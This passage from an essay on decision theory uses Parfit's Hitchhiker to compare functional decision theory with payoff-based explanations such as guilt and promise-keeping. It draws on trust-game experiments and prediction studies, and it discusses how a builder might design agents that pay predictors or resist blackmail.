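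Lehtinen agrees that payoffs should include everything that motivates the players, and that we should expect players in a true prisoner's dilemma to confess. But he denies that their choices in the game can define the payoffs. An observer sees only the outcome the players bring about, so their choices don't show her how they rank the outcomes they avoid. The players never get to choose freely among all the outcomes, either. Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew what Eve had chosen, but Adam doesn't know this in the real game. Lehtinen points out that if we may ask about choices Adam never faces, we could also ask whether he would rather both players cooperated or both confessed. He would pick cooperation, but that wouldn't tell us how he will play.

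Both objections apply to Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver who predicts perfectly leaves behind everyone who would refuse to pay, so nobody in town ever sees a refusal. At the cash machine, the hitchhiker can't choose between losing $1,000 and dying of thirst, even though an FDT agent pays because of that comparison. Binmore's method would class this agent as preferring to be $1,000 poorer, but she would keep the money if offered the same choice with no predictor involved.

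Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, argues that revealed preference is poorly suited to reasoning about situations that never arise. The driver has to reason about such a situation when he asks what a traveller would have done in town and then leaves her behind. Beckmann treats preferences as what determines a choice, so even a traveller who is never rescued can have them. He adds that the description of an outcome must include everything that matters to the agent. For an honest hitchhiker, this includes having broken her word.

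This makes an honest person's values hard to measure. An experimenter can find out what a mug is worth to her by offering her $1,000 with or without it. To find out in the same way how much she minds breaking a promise, he needs her to have made one to somebody first. That recreates much of the hitchhiker's problem, including the possibility that she pays for some other reason.

Beckmann also thinks orthodox game theory has no room for Gauthier's constrained maximiser, because attempts to make sense of her either turn her into an ordinary maximiser with different payoffs or conflict with the theory's basic concepts. Someone who already accepts those concepts will take this as a reason to prefer the payoff explanation, but Gauthier could answer that he was trying to change those concepts.

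### The highest price each traveller would pay

The payoff explanation can be tested once a defender says what the hitchhiker values and how much. Suppose one traveller follows CDT and would pay only to avoid guilt, which she considers as bad as losing $5,000. Another is selfish and follows FDT. Both consider dying as bad as losing $1,000,000.

The guilty traveller pays any price up to $5,000. The driver's accuracy makes no difference to her, because she is already safe when she reaches the cash machine, and she would feel equally guilty about cheating a good or a bad judge of character.

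The FDT traveller compares the expected losses of payers and refusers. For a price *c* and an accuracy *p*, she pays if

*pc* + 1,000,000(1 − *p*) < 1,000,000*p*,

which means that *c* must be less than

1,000,000 × (2*p* − 1)/*p*.

The last column below shows this limit. The middle column is for a traveller whose guilt grows with the benefit she received and is set here at half the benefit's value.

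| Driver's accuracy | Fixed guilt of $5,000 | Guilt worth half the benefit | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 0.60 | $5,000 | $500,000 | $333,333 |
| 0.75 | $5,000 | $500,000 | $666,667 |
| 0.90 | $5,000 | $500,000 | $888,889 |
| 0.99 | $5,000 | $500,000 | $989,899 |

Barta remarks that paying Omega would still be best if Omega were right only 90% or 60% of the time. That is true when the payment is one cent. But if the payment were $400,000, an FDT agent would pay a driver who was right 90% of the time and refuse to pay one who was right 60% of the time.

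The figures are also relevant to Perplexed's observation that people break promises when the stakes are high enough. An FDT agent does this too, so a limit on what a person will pay doesn't show that they are weighing money against guilt. A better test is whether that limit rises with the driver's accuracy.

Guilt that grows with the benefit makes the two explanations harder to separate. If the driver's accuracy is two-thirds, a traveller whose guilt is worth half the benefit will pay at most $500,000, the same as an FDT agent, so an experiment at that accuracy alone couldn't tell them apart. Varying the accuracy would, because only the FDT agent's limit would change. To match FDT at every level of accuracy, the traveller's guilt would have to shrink as the driver became less accurate, and disappear if he judged by tossing a coin. It is hard to think of a reason to attribute such guilt to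 her other than to save the payoff explanation.

Such a test doesn't have to put anyone's life at stake. If a ride is worth $100 to an FDT agent, she will pay up to about $33 for it when the driver's predictions are 60% accurate and up to about $89 when they are 90% accurate. She has to know the accuracy and believe it.

To find the limit of people's guilt, the observer also has to count the travellers the driver leaves behind. Suppose a driver charges $6,000 and predicts with 99% accuracy who will pay. He meets a thousand FDT travellers and a thousand travellers with a fixed guilt of $5,000, and rescues about 990 of the FDT travellers and ten of the others. In town, 99% of the people he rescued pay him. Someone who watched only the cash machine would conclude that almost everyone is willing to pay $6,000, although half of the travellers he met were not.

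### A predictor who never gave her a ride

The test a commenter proposed for parental care also works for the hitchhiker, and it doesn't require high prices. It would add a second predictor, Nomega, who never helped the hitchhiker. Someone who pays Omega because she values Omega's gain should also be willing to pay Nomega. The hitchhiker in the usual story wouldn't, because her rescue didn't depend on paying Nomega.

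This is a good test for general goodwill towards predictors. It is a weaker test of theory 1a, because a supporter of that theory can say that the traveller values Omega's gain in particular. The supporter must then explain why she favours Omega, and the obvious explanation is that Omega rescued her. In that case her goodwill is gratitude, and she has no reason to be grateful to Nomega. Someone who is only keeping a promise won't pay Nomega either. So a traveller who pays Omega and refuses Nomega isn't a general altruist, but her behaviour fits almost any other explanation.

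The next table adds other situations. The altruist values a dollar for someone else as much as $1.10 for herself, and for the promise-keeper, breaking her word is as bad as losing $5,000. Both follow CDT. The constrained maximiser, who follows Gauthier's original theory, and the FDT agent have only self-interested values.

| Situation | Altruist | Promise-keeper | Constrained maximiser | FDT agent |
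|---|---|---|---|---|
| She promised $1,000 to a driver who is 99% accurate | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| She promised that driver $400,000 | Pays | Refuses | Pays if the price seems fair | Pays |
| She promised $1,000 to a driver who judges no better than chance | Pays | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Omega rescued her because it predicted that she would pay $1,000, and she promised nothing | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
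| She promised $1,000 to a driver who would have rescued anyone | Pays | Pays | Depends on whether she thinks the agreement benefited her | Refuses |
| Nomega asks her for $1,000 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

All four pay in the ordinary hitchhiker case, so that case can't be used to tell them apart. The constrained maximiser pays even the driver who judges no better than chance, because she adopted her disposition for its benefits over many dealings and doesn't recalculate them for each driver. It is hard to tell her from the promise-keeper without raising the price.

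The FDT agent's behaviour is easier to distinguish. She pays Omega without having promised anything, which rules out promise-keeping and constrained maximisation, and she refuses Nomega, which rules out altruism. Gratitude could still explain both choices if it were worth more than $1,000 to her. But a grateful person would be at least as willing to pay a driver who would have rescued anyone, since he was kinder than Omega. An FDT agent would not pay him, even if she had promised to. Paying only the rescuer who would otherwise have let her die is very strange by ordinary moral standards, but it is what FDT predicts for a selfish agent. If real people instead paid the kinder driver and refused Omega, that would be strong evidence against FDT as an explanation of why they pay.

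One kind of payoff explanation survives even this test. MacIntosh advised the hitchhiker to acquire a preference for paying drivers who would have left her behind if she had been going to refuse. If this preference is strong enough, she pays Omega, refuses Nomega and does not pay the driver who would have rescued anyone. She follows CDT and does this because she wants to. An observer who allows preferences of this kind cannot use any row in the table to distinguish her from an FDT agent.

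Asking the two women how they feel may not tell them apart either, if Barta is right that a decision procedure can feel like love or gratitude. He also suggests imagining the hitchhiker as a computer program whose source code the driver can read. The driver could then check whether the program stores a value for paying such drivers or works out each time what they would have predicted, which no record of the hitchhiker's payments would show.

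## Experiments on promises and on predicting who will keep them

Economists have paid students to play games in which one player decides whether to reward a stranger for trusting her, much as the hitchhiker decides whether to pay the driver. Other experimenters have tested whether people can tell, after a short conversation, who will cooperate with them. The games help explain why people pay, and the conversation experiments show whether a human driver could predict that a hitchhiker will pay.

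### The hitchhiker's choice for four dollars

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a trust game with two players, A and B. A can stay out, which gives each player $5, or trust B. If A trusts B, B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or keep $10 and roll a die. If B rolls, A gets nothing if the die shows a one and $12 otherwise, which averages $10.

B is in much the same position as the hitchhiker. She gains if A trusts her, and A has a reason to trust her only if she seems likely to roll. But once A has trusted her, rolling leaves her $4 worse off. A selfish CDT agent therefore wouldn't roll, and if A foresaw this, A would stay out.

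The game also differs from the hitchhiker's problem. A never questions B or studies her face, and never learns what she chose, since an unlucky roll can also leave A with nothing. B chooses before she knows whether A trusted her, although her choice counts only if A did. This makes her more like the blindfolded hitchhiker, who should pay according to EDT. But B gains only $5 from A's trust if she rolls, and $9 if she doesn't, so an EDT agent would roll only if A was at least 1.8 times as likely to have trusted her if she rolled as if she didn't.

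The players were at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In some sessions B could first write A a message, and in others A could write to B. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which each player got $7 if A stayed out.

| Payoff if A stays out | Messages | A trusts B | B rolls | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | None | 56% | 44% | 45 |
| $5 | From B to A | 74% | 67% | 42 |
| $5 | From A to B | 67% | 39% | 46 |
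| $7 | None | 23% | 25% | 48 |
| $7 | From B to A | 47% | 49% | 49 |

B was more likely to roll if she could write to A, but not if A could write to her. Of the 48 B's who promised to roll, 79% did, compared with 33% of the 43 who could have promised but didn't. Some of those who promised would probably have rolled anyway, so the difference overstates the effect of promising. The comparison between sessions with and without messages is more reliable, because players didn't choose which kind of session to join.

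### Guilt about disappointing someone

Charness and Dufwenberg wanted to know whether B rolls to avoid feeling guilty about disappointing A. They asked the A's to guess how many B's would roll, and asked the B's to guess what the A's had guessed. In all five groups, B's who rolled gave higher guesses than B's who didn't. For example, when B could send a message in the $5 version, those who rolled put the A's average guess at 73%, compared with 45% for those who didn't.

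The effect of messages is hard to explain by altruism or a liking for equal shares, because B already knows what each player will get from each choice and a message doesn't change that. Gratitude of the kind Rabin described would make B less inclined to cooperate after a promise. If A trusts B because of her promise, A is looking after their own interests, so B has less kindness to repay.

B might also have rolled to impress the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure, designed to remove concerns about what an outside observer would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

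However, the players' guesses are weaker evidence for guilt than they seem. Someone who plans to roll, perhaps because she is generous, may think that other people can predict this. She will then guess that A expects her to roll, even if A's expectations have no effect on her choice.

### Keeping one's own promise

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated the effect of promises from the effect of expectations by switching partners. 192 students in Jena played eight rounds, each with a different person. Two players exchanged short typed messages before either knew which of them would make the decision. The computer then gave one of them almost the same choice as B: keep €14, or keep €10 and give the other player a five-in-six chance of €12. The other player had no decision to make.

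In half the pairs, the computer first replaced the other player with someone from a different pair. The person making the decision knew about the switch and could read her new partner's earlier conversation, but he didn't know about the switch. If somebody else had made him a promise, he would therefore expect just as much as if she had made it.

Players who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time with their original partner, but only 54% of the time with a new partner who had received someone else's promise. They thought the two partners had almost the same expectations, 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, so if people kept promises only to avoid disappointing others, they should have rolled about equally often for both. When the new partner had received no promise, players thought his expectations were lower, at 0.62, but still rolled 52% of the time.

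These results count against the idea that promises work mainly because people don't want to disappoint others. They don't rule out guilt, because, as Vanberg points out, people may feel guilty about breaking their word whatever the other person expects. The results are therefore evidence for *g*, the utility a person loses by breaking a promise, over θ, how much she minds disappointing someone. Both belong to the payoff explanation, so evidence against one doesn't show that people have an unusual way of deciding.

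FDT doesn't explain the 19-point difference by itself. The other player makes no decision, so a selfish FDT agent gains nothing if he predicts that she will roll. She might still roll if she thought that the other people in the room reasoned as she did, because any of them could have been deciding how much to give her. But that reason would apply equally to a new partner and the original one.

Gauthier's constrained maximisation fits Vanberg's results better. Before the players know who will decide, each can expect €10 if both would roll and €7 if neither would. By exchanging promises they make a mutually beneficial agreement. A constrained maximiser would keep it, but she has no agreement with the new partner. Vanberg's players may therefore have been honouring agreements, which differs slightly from keeping one-sided promises like the hitchhiker's.

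The experiment had only six sessions, which Vanberg treats as six independent observations. Players also became less likely to roll as they gained experience, by about two percentage points a round in one of his statistical models. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, defends Binmore's view that selfishness and learning explain most behaviour in such experiments, and this decline gives that view some support. But people who had promised their original partner still rolled in nearly three-quarters of cases.

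### When expectations matter

In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) changed what the recipient of a message could expect while keeping the original partners together. They recruited 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One player sent a message, and the other decided whether to stay in the game or leave with $2. If he stayed, a random device determined whether the first player could give him anything. The chance that she could was five in six with some devices and one in six with others. Both players learned which device they had, but only the first player learned whether she could give.

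A player who was able to give might therefore be paired with someone who had good reason to hope for money or someone who expected almost nothing. She could give the other player up to $12, which would cost her up to $4. Players who had promised to give something gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. Among players who hadn't promised, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

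Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that people care about disappointing someone only when their own promise supports that person's expectations. This would explain why Vanberg's players ignored promises that somebody else had made. However, the device's effect wasn't significantly larger for people who promised than for those who sent other messages, so the evidence that a promise is necessary is weaker than the evidence that expectations matter. Each player also chose an amount for both devices, which may have encouraged some to choose different amounts for the two.

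In any case, the effect is small. Someone who fully trusted a promise of $12 could expect $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one, but promisers gave only 60 cents less on average with the unreliable device. People who promised gave about $2.16 more than people who didn't. That difference includes any dislike of breaking promises, but also any other difference between people who make promises and people who don't.

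A promise also seems to need more than the right words to change behavior. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send either a ready-made promise or nothing, and they behaved much as players did when no messages were possible. If everyone lost a fixed amount of utility by breaking any promise, a ready-made promise should have worked as well as one in the player's own words.

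These experiments support the payoff explanation for small sums. Someone who is sure that A trusted her, and rolls only because she promised, must mind breaking her word more than losing $4, though perhaps not more than losing $1,000. None of these experiments varied how accurately the other player could predict a subject's choice, which would be a better way to distinguish guilt from FDT.

### How well the other player predicted the choice

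The counts from Charness and Dufwenberg's sessions also give a rough measure of how accurately people predict who will roll. When B could send a message, A's trusted 36 of the 52 B's who rolled (69%) and 18 of the 39 who didn't (46%). If a driver rescued payers and refusers at these rates, the hitchhiker would be much better off as a payer, since with the usual stakes a payer would expect to lose about $308,000 and a refuser about $538,000.

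In the game itself, A would need to be a better judge for B to do better as someone who rolls. A would have to be at least 1.8 times as likely to trust people who roll as people who don't in the $5 version, and at least 2.33 times as likely in the $7 version.

| Payoff if A stays out | A's trust in B's who rolled | A's trust in B's who didn't | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 75% | 71% | 1.05 | 1.80 |
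| $7 | 63% | 32% | 1.95 | 2.33 |

B's who didn't roll therefore did better on average in both versions, even though A's trusted them less often.

A's predictions depended largely on whether B had made a promise. A's trusted 30 of the 38 B's who promised and then rolled, and eight of the ten who promised and didn't roll. They trusted honest and false promises at almost the same rate, although ten false promises are too few to be sure of this.

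A selfish FDT agent who knew that A couldn't tell the difference would promise to roll and then keep the $14. Yet most of the people who promised did roll, as we would expect of the promise-keeper described earlier, who pays even a driver who judges no better than chance. Keeping promises could also be a habit that people form in everyday life, where others can often see their faces and hear their voices.

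### Predictions after a conversation

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) gave people a better chance to judge each other. They put 99 participants into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The participants knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two in their group, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. Anyone who meant to cheat therefore had a reason to seem honest, as does a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay. The participants predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance.

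*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies. In the first, people's predictions were no better than chance. Sparks and colleagues then combined all three with the original experiment and two others, one by Jeannette Brosig and one by Lawrence Reed and colleagues. Together, the six studies included 702 participants and 1,368 predictions, and they supported the original finding that people can predict each other's choices after a brief conversation.

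Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) reached a different result in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*. They had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three, without telling them that a game would follow. Each student could then keep $3 or give it to another, who would receive double. Students gave the money away in 66% of cases, but their conversation partners predicted these choices no better than chance. An earlier study had linked crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face to selfish choices, but these behaviors didn't predict the choices in this one.

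The difference is more likely to come from knowing about the game than from the length of the conversation. Brosig's and Reed's participants knew about the game and predicted each other successfully, though they also talked for only ten minutes. People who know what decision is coming can ask each other what they will do, then judge whether the answer is sincere. People who have only made small talk have to guess how someone will behave in a situation that neither of them has mentioned. The driver in the desert has the easier task, because he can ask the hitchhiker whether she will pay.

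Manson and colleagues report that Brosig's result held even when she excluded predictions about people who openly admitted that they would cheat, so those admissions alone would not explain it. Some participants may also have cooperated because they could see that their partner trusted them. A correct prediction would then have helped to cause the behaviour it predicted, and the driver could rely on this only if his trust still mattered to the hitchhiker in town.

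A driver who could judge only by the hitchhiker's face might do worse. Slepian and Ames (2016) describe the evidence on judging trustworthiness from faces as mixed. They suggest that people who look trustworthy may come to behave that way because others treat them as trustworthy. If so, a driver could correctly predict from a hitchhiker's face that she would pay, without detecting anything she was thinking.

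### Whether better than chance is good enough

People can predict better than chance without being very accurate. Someone who predicted that all of Manson's students would give the money would have been right 66% of the time without being able to tell who would give and who wouldn't. For the hitchhiker, it matters how much more often the driver rescues payers than refusers.

With her stakes, it is better to be a payer even if the driver rescues payers only 0.1% more often than non-payers. So if the ability that Sparks and colleagues found extends to the desert, an ordinary human driver can probably predict accurately enough to make being a payer better.

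Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma requires much more accuracy. The payoffs in Frank's experiment were $3 for exploiting a cooperator, $2 for joint cooperation, $1 for joint cheating and nothing for being exploited. These are Gauthier's payoffs multiplied by three, so we can use his condition. Suppose everyone is as accurate at recognising constrained maximisers as at recognising cheats. When half the population are constrained maximisers, their judgements must be right more than 75% of the time for them to do better than cheats. When two-thirds are, the figure is about 71%. Judgements that are better than chance could still be well below these figures.

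The experiments may also make prediction look easier than it would be in the desert, where a refuser has to deceive the driver to save her own life. Participants in Frank's experiment could gain only a dollar by cheating a cooperator. They were also students at the same university and might have expected to meet again, which would have given even selfish people a reason to cooperate.

### Believing that others can read you

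People might cooperate because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that others can read their intentions. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) model this idea with players who care only about their own payoffs. A player in their model intends to cooperate but believes that if she decides to cheat instead, the other player may notice and cheat too.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can pay *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*. Let α be the probability that the other player would notice her change of mind, and let β be the probability that he will otherwise cooperate. If she cooperates, she expects

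β*b* − *c*.

If she cheats, she saves *c*, but he gives her the benefit only if he was going to cooperate and doesn't notice. She expects

(1 − α)β*b*.

Cooperating is therefore better if

αβ*b* > *c*.

If the benefit is ten times the cost and she thinks there is a 60% chance that he will cooperate, she needs only a one-in-six chance of being noticed. If the benefit is only twice the cost and β is 0.5, she wouldn't quite have enough reason to cooperate even if she were certain he would notice.

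Most players in laboratories can't see each other, so their true α is often zero. Capraro and Halpern think people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where they are arguably inappropriate. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. On this account, people cooperate because of a possibly false belief, without valuing cooperation or following an unusual decision theory. A selfish CDT agent with the same belief would cooperate too, because she would think changing her mind could cause the other player to cheat her.

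The model can explain several experimental findings. For example, people tend to contribute more to a shared fund when the group is larger. In the model, this is because more people might notice if a player changed her mind about contributing, and stop contributing themselves. Suppose each dollar contributed gives every member 50 cents, and αβ is 0.2. By Capraro and Halpern's formula, contributing is then worthwhile for a selfish player only if the group has more than six people.

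Models in which people care about others have mixed success with the same patterns. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, in which people dislike unequal payoffs, makes no clear prediction about group size under Capraro and Halpern's assumptions. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's model, in which people care about their share of the total, can fit each of the four games Capraro and Halpern consider, but Capraro and Halpern couldn't find one version that fits all four. Under this model, people would also burn a dollar rather than give it to a stranger and create inequality, but in an experiment over 90% of people gave the dollar away.

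But a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever gets least, fits all the patterns that the translucent-player model does. So the overall pattern of cooperation doesn't show whether people are unselfish or are selfish but believe that others can read their intentions. Capraro and Halpern don't claim that theirs is the only explanation. They hadn't measured α, and their explanation assumes that enough people have suitable beliefs. An experimenter could test their model by changing how visible players think their intentions are while keeping the payoffs the same.

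The model fits the hitchhiker better in the desert than in town. While the driver is watching her, she may believe that he would notice if she stopped intending to pay. In town, he can no longer respond to a change of mind. Capraro and Halpern say that a player who knows what the other has done has no reason to fear that her intentions will be detected, so their model predicts that she will cheat. They cite an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which about 90% of people cheated when they knew the other player's choice, compared with 63% when they didn't. The same reasoning would lead a selfish hitchhiker to keep her $1,000, unless she pays out of a habit of keeping promises that she formed when people could detect her intentions.

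## Building an agent that pays

A builder who wants an agent to pay the driver can add something to its values, such as a dislike of breaking promises, and have it follow CDT. Or the builder can leave the agent's values unchanged and have it follow FDT. If the agent works for an owner who cares only about the stated payoffs, we can judge both designs by how well the owner does, whatever the agent values.

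### Care and pride

Schwarz thinks FDT gives bad advice, but he accepts that people who would follow it often do better. He offers builders another way to get the same results. One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma between Twinky and her clone. Each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. If Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she can stay silent and still follow CDT. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if Twinky is also silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever Twinky does.

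This works reliably only if she cares a great deal about the clone. If she values a year of the clone's time less than a ninth as much as a year of her own, confessing is always better. If she values it half as much, silence is better only if she thinks the clone is at least 42% likely to stay silent too.

Schwarz's other example is a man with an embarrassing secret. A blackmailer demands hush money, and if the man refuses, both the secret and the blackmail come out. A selfish CDT agent pays, so he is worth blackmailing. Schwarz would give him enough pride that he would rather ruin them both than submit. A blackmailer who can see this has no reason to approach him.

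Neither pride nor care would get a hitchhiker out of the desert. Pride doesn't affect her choice, and care makes her pay only if she values the driver's money more than her own, so she also needs honesty. Pride and care can also conflict, since a man who cares about everybody has a small extra reason to pay the blackmailer. Schwarz grants that his caring agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks this hardly matters because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. He also grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT.

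Defenders of FDT reply that Schwarz has replaced the problem with an easier one. The blackmail story fixes how bad it is to pay and how bad it is to be exposed, and giving the agent pride changes those values. If a chess program loses, its builder should improve its play, not redefine checkmate. A commenter on Schwarz's post added that adding things to the utility function blurs the distinction between goals and strategies, and leaves us with no standard for judging decision theories.

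Schwarz is willing to change the problem because he is asking which agent a designer should build. The reply to him succeeds as an argument about decision theories, since a proud man's refusal doesn't show that CDT gives a selfish man good advice. But the builder can still judge agents by the owner's payoffs. Builders of chess programs have long done something similar. The rules reward only checkmate, but many programs also assign points to captured pieces because this helps them win more games.

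### How accurate the blackmailer must be

Suppose the owner loses 1 if the agent pays the blackmailer, 9 if it refuses after being threatened, and nothing if it is never threatened. The blackmailer correctly predicts whether an agent would pay with probability *p*, and she threatens only those she expects to pay. An agent that would pay is threatened with probability *p*, so the owner's expected loss is *p*. An agent that would refuse is threatened only when she predicts wrongly, so the expected loss is 9(1 − *p*). The two losses are equal at *p* = 0.9.

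| Blackmailer's accuracy | Expected cost of an agent that pays | Expected cost of an agent that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

An FDT agent that knows the blackmailer's accuracy pays when it is below 0.9 and refuses when it is above. A CDT agent refuses at every accuracy if its pride makes paying worse by more than 8. At an accuracy of 0.6, the owner of the proud agent therefore loses 3 more on average than the owner of an agent that pays. The builder could make pride depend on the blackmailer's accuracy, but the agent would then be doing much the same calculation as an FDT agent.

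For a demand *c* and a harm *H*, refusing is the better policy if *p* exceeds *H*/(*H* + *c*). This threshold bears on one of Schwarz's strongest objections to FDT. In his example, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He says that you should obviously pay, but that FDT tells you to refuse. A commenter replied that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin means losing $100,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer predicts correctly more than 99.999% of the time, but refuses to pay $99,000 if she is right just over half the time.

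Schwarz accepted that the verdict depends on the blackmailer's accuracy, but replied that if she is reliable enough, under FDT you should still accept ruin rather than pay a dollar. So FDT is less reckless than his example suggests, though he and its defenders still disagree about the extreme case. When the blackmailer demands little, refusing is the better policy only if she is almost never wrong, whereas in Parfit's Hitchhiker a low price makes paying the better policy even if the driver's predictions are barely better than chance.

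### Which predictors the agent will meet

Schwarz calls his case of the demon who rewards two-boxers Newcomb's Revenge. A builder whose agent may meet either this demon or Newcomb's original predictor can compare the designs by how likely each meeting is. Let *n* be the chance of meeting the original predictor and *v* the chance of meeting the vengeful one, and suppose both predict perfectly. An agent built to take one box in the original problem can expect

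1,000,000*n* + 1,000*v*,

and an agent built to take both can expect

1,000*n* + 1,001,000*v*.

The one-boxing agent does better if *n* is more than about 1.001 times *v*, so the builder has to judge which predictor is more common.

Changing the agent's values doesn't remove this uncertainty. Someone could just as easily reward proud agents or punish kind ones, and swindlers already look for people who keep their promises. But vengeful predictors are probably rare, as a commenter told Schwarz, which favours building an agent that pays.

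The comparison also depends on when the builder starts counting gains and losses. Schwarz thinks the best test of a decision theory is how its followers do across many problems, however they came to face them. A selfish CDT agent usually wins on that test, because it keeps $1,000 at the cash machine and the test excludes the times it was left in the desert. But he agrees that an engineer would count what happens over the agent's whole lifetime, including the times its owner loses it in the desert.

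Machines may also face Newcomb-like problems more often than people do, because machines can be copied. A commenter on Schwarz's post described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that decide by majority vote. Schwarz turned this into a story about three pilots who have the same information and vote on whether to continue or divert to the nearest airport. One pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree. Since they have the same information, a disagreement suggests that something is wrong with one of them, in which case diverting is safer. So a pilot who follows CDT seems to have a reason to vote for diverting even when nothing is wrong with the flight. The other two reason the same way, so the plane never reaches its destination.

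An EDT pilot votes to continue. Schwarz found the case perplexing at first glance and noted that it would be fairly easy to set up. For machines, he suggested that each autopilot decide as if the others didn't exist, and that the plane divert if their decisions differ. That would work, but the engineers have to spot the problem before takeoff.

### Values that reach too far

A value added to an agent affects every choice it applies to, including many the builder didn't consider. An agent that hates breaking promises pays the driver who would otherwise have left it to die, as the builder intended. It also pays a driver who would have rescued it anyway, and perhaps a swindler who obtained its promise and delivered nothing. The owner gains from the first payment but loses from the others.

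A fixed dislike of breaking promises limits the price the agent can credibly offer, as the earlier comparison of price ceilings showed. The builder can raise the limit by making the dislike stronger, but this can also make the agent refuse profitable contracts. Suppose the agent treats a broken promise as a loss of $1,000,000, and there is a 2% chance that a bank failure or an accident will stop it from keeping any given promise. Every promise then carries an expected penalty of $20,000, so the agent will turn down a contract that would have earned the owner $5,000.

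Similarly, a proud agent that hates giving in to threats may wrongly refuse to settle a justified claim because the claimant has mentioned a lawsuit. MacIntosh's narrower preference, for paying only drivers who would otherwise have left the agent behind, would prevent most of the wasted payments. But to act on it, the agent has to work out what the driver would have done, which is most of what an FDT agent does.

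### Procedures that nobody has finished

A builder who chooses FDT has to write a program that works out which events depend on the agent's decision, but there is no settled account of this dependence. Part of the difficulty comes from the impossible suppositions described earlier. Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes its function gives a different answer to one problem should keep the function's answers to other problems fixed.

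Suppose an agent is considering whether to refuse to pay a driver who charges $1,000. If it also imagines refusing to pay a driver who charges $900, then refusing the first seems to lose it both rescues, although the second driver has nothing to do with this choice. If it holds every other answer fixed, it may miss real connections between problems that differ only in a detail. The builder has to decide which answers should change together, and FDT doesn't yet include a rule for deciding this.

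Other people could exploit the agent by claiming that their past behaviour depended on its future choices. In an example that Schwarz developed with a commenter, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She proves to him that, before paying, she had worked out whether someone following FDT would return the $9. If not, she would have given him only $10. An FDT agent in Fred's place would return the $9, because it would then end up with $11 rather than $10. In the commenter's original version, Fred had earned the $20 by walking her dog.

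Fred resembles the hitchhiker, who also pays for something she already has, but he also resembles a blackmail victim, since Alice gets his money by telling him how badly she would have treated him otherwise. An FDT agent in Fred's place can refuse if people like Alice would stop underpaying those they expected to refuse. If Alice would have underpaid it anyway, out of habit, the agent pays. It therefore needs to know why Alice behaves as she does, and she has a strong incentive to mislead it.

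Both designs can lead to a terrible loss when a predictor makes a mistake. Bomb is the extreme example for FDT, but a proud CDT agent also loses the full 9 when a blackmailer wrongly expects it to pay. The builder accepts this risk by making the agent refuse blackmail, and can avoid it only by building an agent that is worth blackmailing.

### A CDT agent with access to its own code

Instead of choosing between the designs, the builder might make a selfish CDT agent and let it rewrite itself. Suppose the agent gets access to its code on Monday morning and expects to meet drivers later that week who will read the code. Rewriting itself to pay those drivers would cause them to rescue it, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

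Schwarz calls this kind of change binding. The agent doesn't much care whether the new program treats refusing as a huge loss or follows a different decision theory, as long as the program pays the drivers and does nothing else the agent would now regret. The agent's choice of program also depends on whom it expects to meet. If it thought Newcomb's Revenge was more common than Newcomb's problem, it would rewrite itself as a two-boxer.

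If a driver copied the agent's code on Sunday, nothing the agent does on Monday can change his copy. The agent therefore sees no benefit in paying him, and writes a program that keeps the money if he rescues it. The driver can run the Sunday copy forward, see it write this program, and leave the agent in the desert. An FDT agent in the same position would pay him and live. If two drivers were equally accurate and asked the same price, the rewritten agent would pay only the one who had read the later version.

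The date of copying matters too. If someone copies the agent after Monday's rewrite, the two copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because the agent knew when it rewrote itself that it was choosing the code for both. If someone copied it on Sunday, each copy rewrites itself separately and can't cause the other to become more cooperative, so they cheat each other.

Yudkowsky and Soares noted that such a change comes too late for predictions already made. This is a practical concern for software, because developers keep old versions and an outsider may have one too. A builder can largely avoid the problem by choosing the final design before anyone has examined the agent, but then still has to choose between added values and a new procedure.

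### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what happens when players hand their decisions to programs that can read each other's code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. With the restaurant payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get $400 each. If one of them switches to a different program, the other player's program cheats her and she gets at most $200.

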